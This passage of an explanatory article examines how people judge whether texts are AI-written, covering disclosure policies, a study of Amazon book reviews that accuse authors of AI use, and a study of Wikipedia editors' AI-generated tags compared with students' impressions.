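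A shared format would help authors who don't know what to write. Oxford University Press has updated its guidelines, and other organisations are working on a global reporting standard. Verification is harder, because authors can leave awkward prompts out of a log. In a formal model of content platforms, *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) finds that penalties can keep creators from concealing AI use under some conditions, but that under others the platform does best by setting no penalty and letting some creators hide it. A journal that depends on a steady supply of good papers could have the same incentive to tolerate concealment.

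### Book reviewers who blame AI

Without reliable declarations, people who judge texts guess whether AI wrote them. Victor Dibia studied such guesses in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, using 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of bestsellers. The full sample had 78 books in eight categories, from gardening to computer security. A language model scored how strongly each review accused the book of being AI-written, and Dibia checked 50 scores by hand.

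Suspicion of AI use came up in 38 reviews (4.4%), including 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI (35.1%), all about three titles. No other category exceeded 6%. These are shares of the most prominent complaints, so they probably overstate how often readers in general suspect AI.

Some accusations came with good evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or pictures of the wrong plants, but many did not. Of the 36 accusations that could be classified, seven gave no evidence, and another seven mainly complained that the content was shallow. Two reviewers called books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, "AI-generated" as a way of saying the writing was bad.

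Among reviews that strongly complained of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books on non-technical subjects. Books about AI may contain more AI text, so this difference isn't necessarily due to prejudice. But some reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the skilled annotators in Russell and colleagues' experiment associated AI with nearly perfect grammar.

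### Wikipedia editors and their changing reasons

Wikipedia's editors are closer to professional checkers, because they can tag a page as AI-generated and then repair it. For *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 11,882 such tags from October 2024 to September 2026, including 6,046 for which editors gave a reason. They also surveyed 74 high school students and undergraduates in Vermont about what makes writing seem AI-generated.

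The two groups often looked for opposite signs. Students said AI writing was neutral and unemotional, while Wikipedia editors objected to enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Some students cited mistakes as a sign of AI, and others cited the lack of them. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people suspect AI when a text doesn't suit its setting, since friends expect feeling and encyclopedia articles are supposed to avoid it. Both groups could also be right about the texts they see, because a chatbot may sound too flat in a message to a friend and too excited in an article about a small town.

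The editors' reasons also changed quickly. In December 2025, editors named a feature of the text, such as its vocabulary or structure, in roughly 80% of their reasons. By September 2026, they did so in fewer than 20% and cited an outside source in more than 80%. At first that source was usually an essay listing signs of AI writing, but from July it was mostly a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text. Of the 1,801 reasons that cited the noticeboard, 1,475 contained only the link.

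Three editors placed 70% of the tags, so the figures partly reflect their habits. The trend remained when the researchers left those three out, though it appeared later. A link isn't necessarily a worse reason, since the noticeboard may contain a careful discussion of the page. But an editor who sees only the tag can't tell which sentence caused concern. Morgenstern and colleagues did not test whether the tags were correct, so these data don't show whether the editors became better or worse at recognising AI text.

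Wrongly guessing that AI wrote a passage may do little harm to an article's quality. A promotional sentence doesn't belong in an encyclopedia whoever wrote it, so removing it improves the page. The accusation may do more harm to the author. Some of the students thought that a person who says "this feels very chatgpt" in an argument may just want to dismiss the other side.

A popular tool called Humanizer turns Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing into instructions for removing those signs from AI text. Authors who want to hide their AI use can run a draft through it, while people who wrote every word themselves may never have heard of the list. If many authors hide their AI use this way, a growing share of accusations will fall on authors who had nothing to hide.
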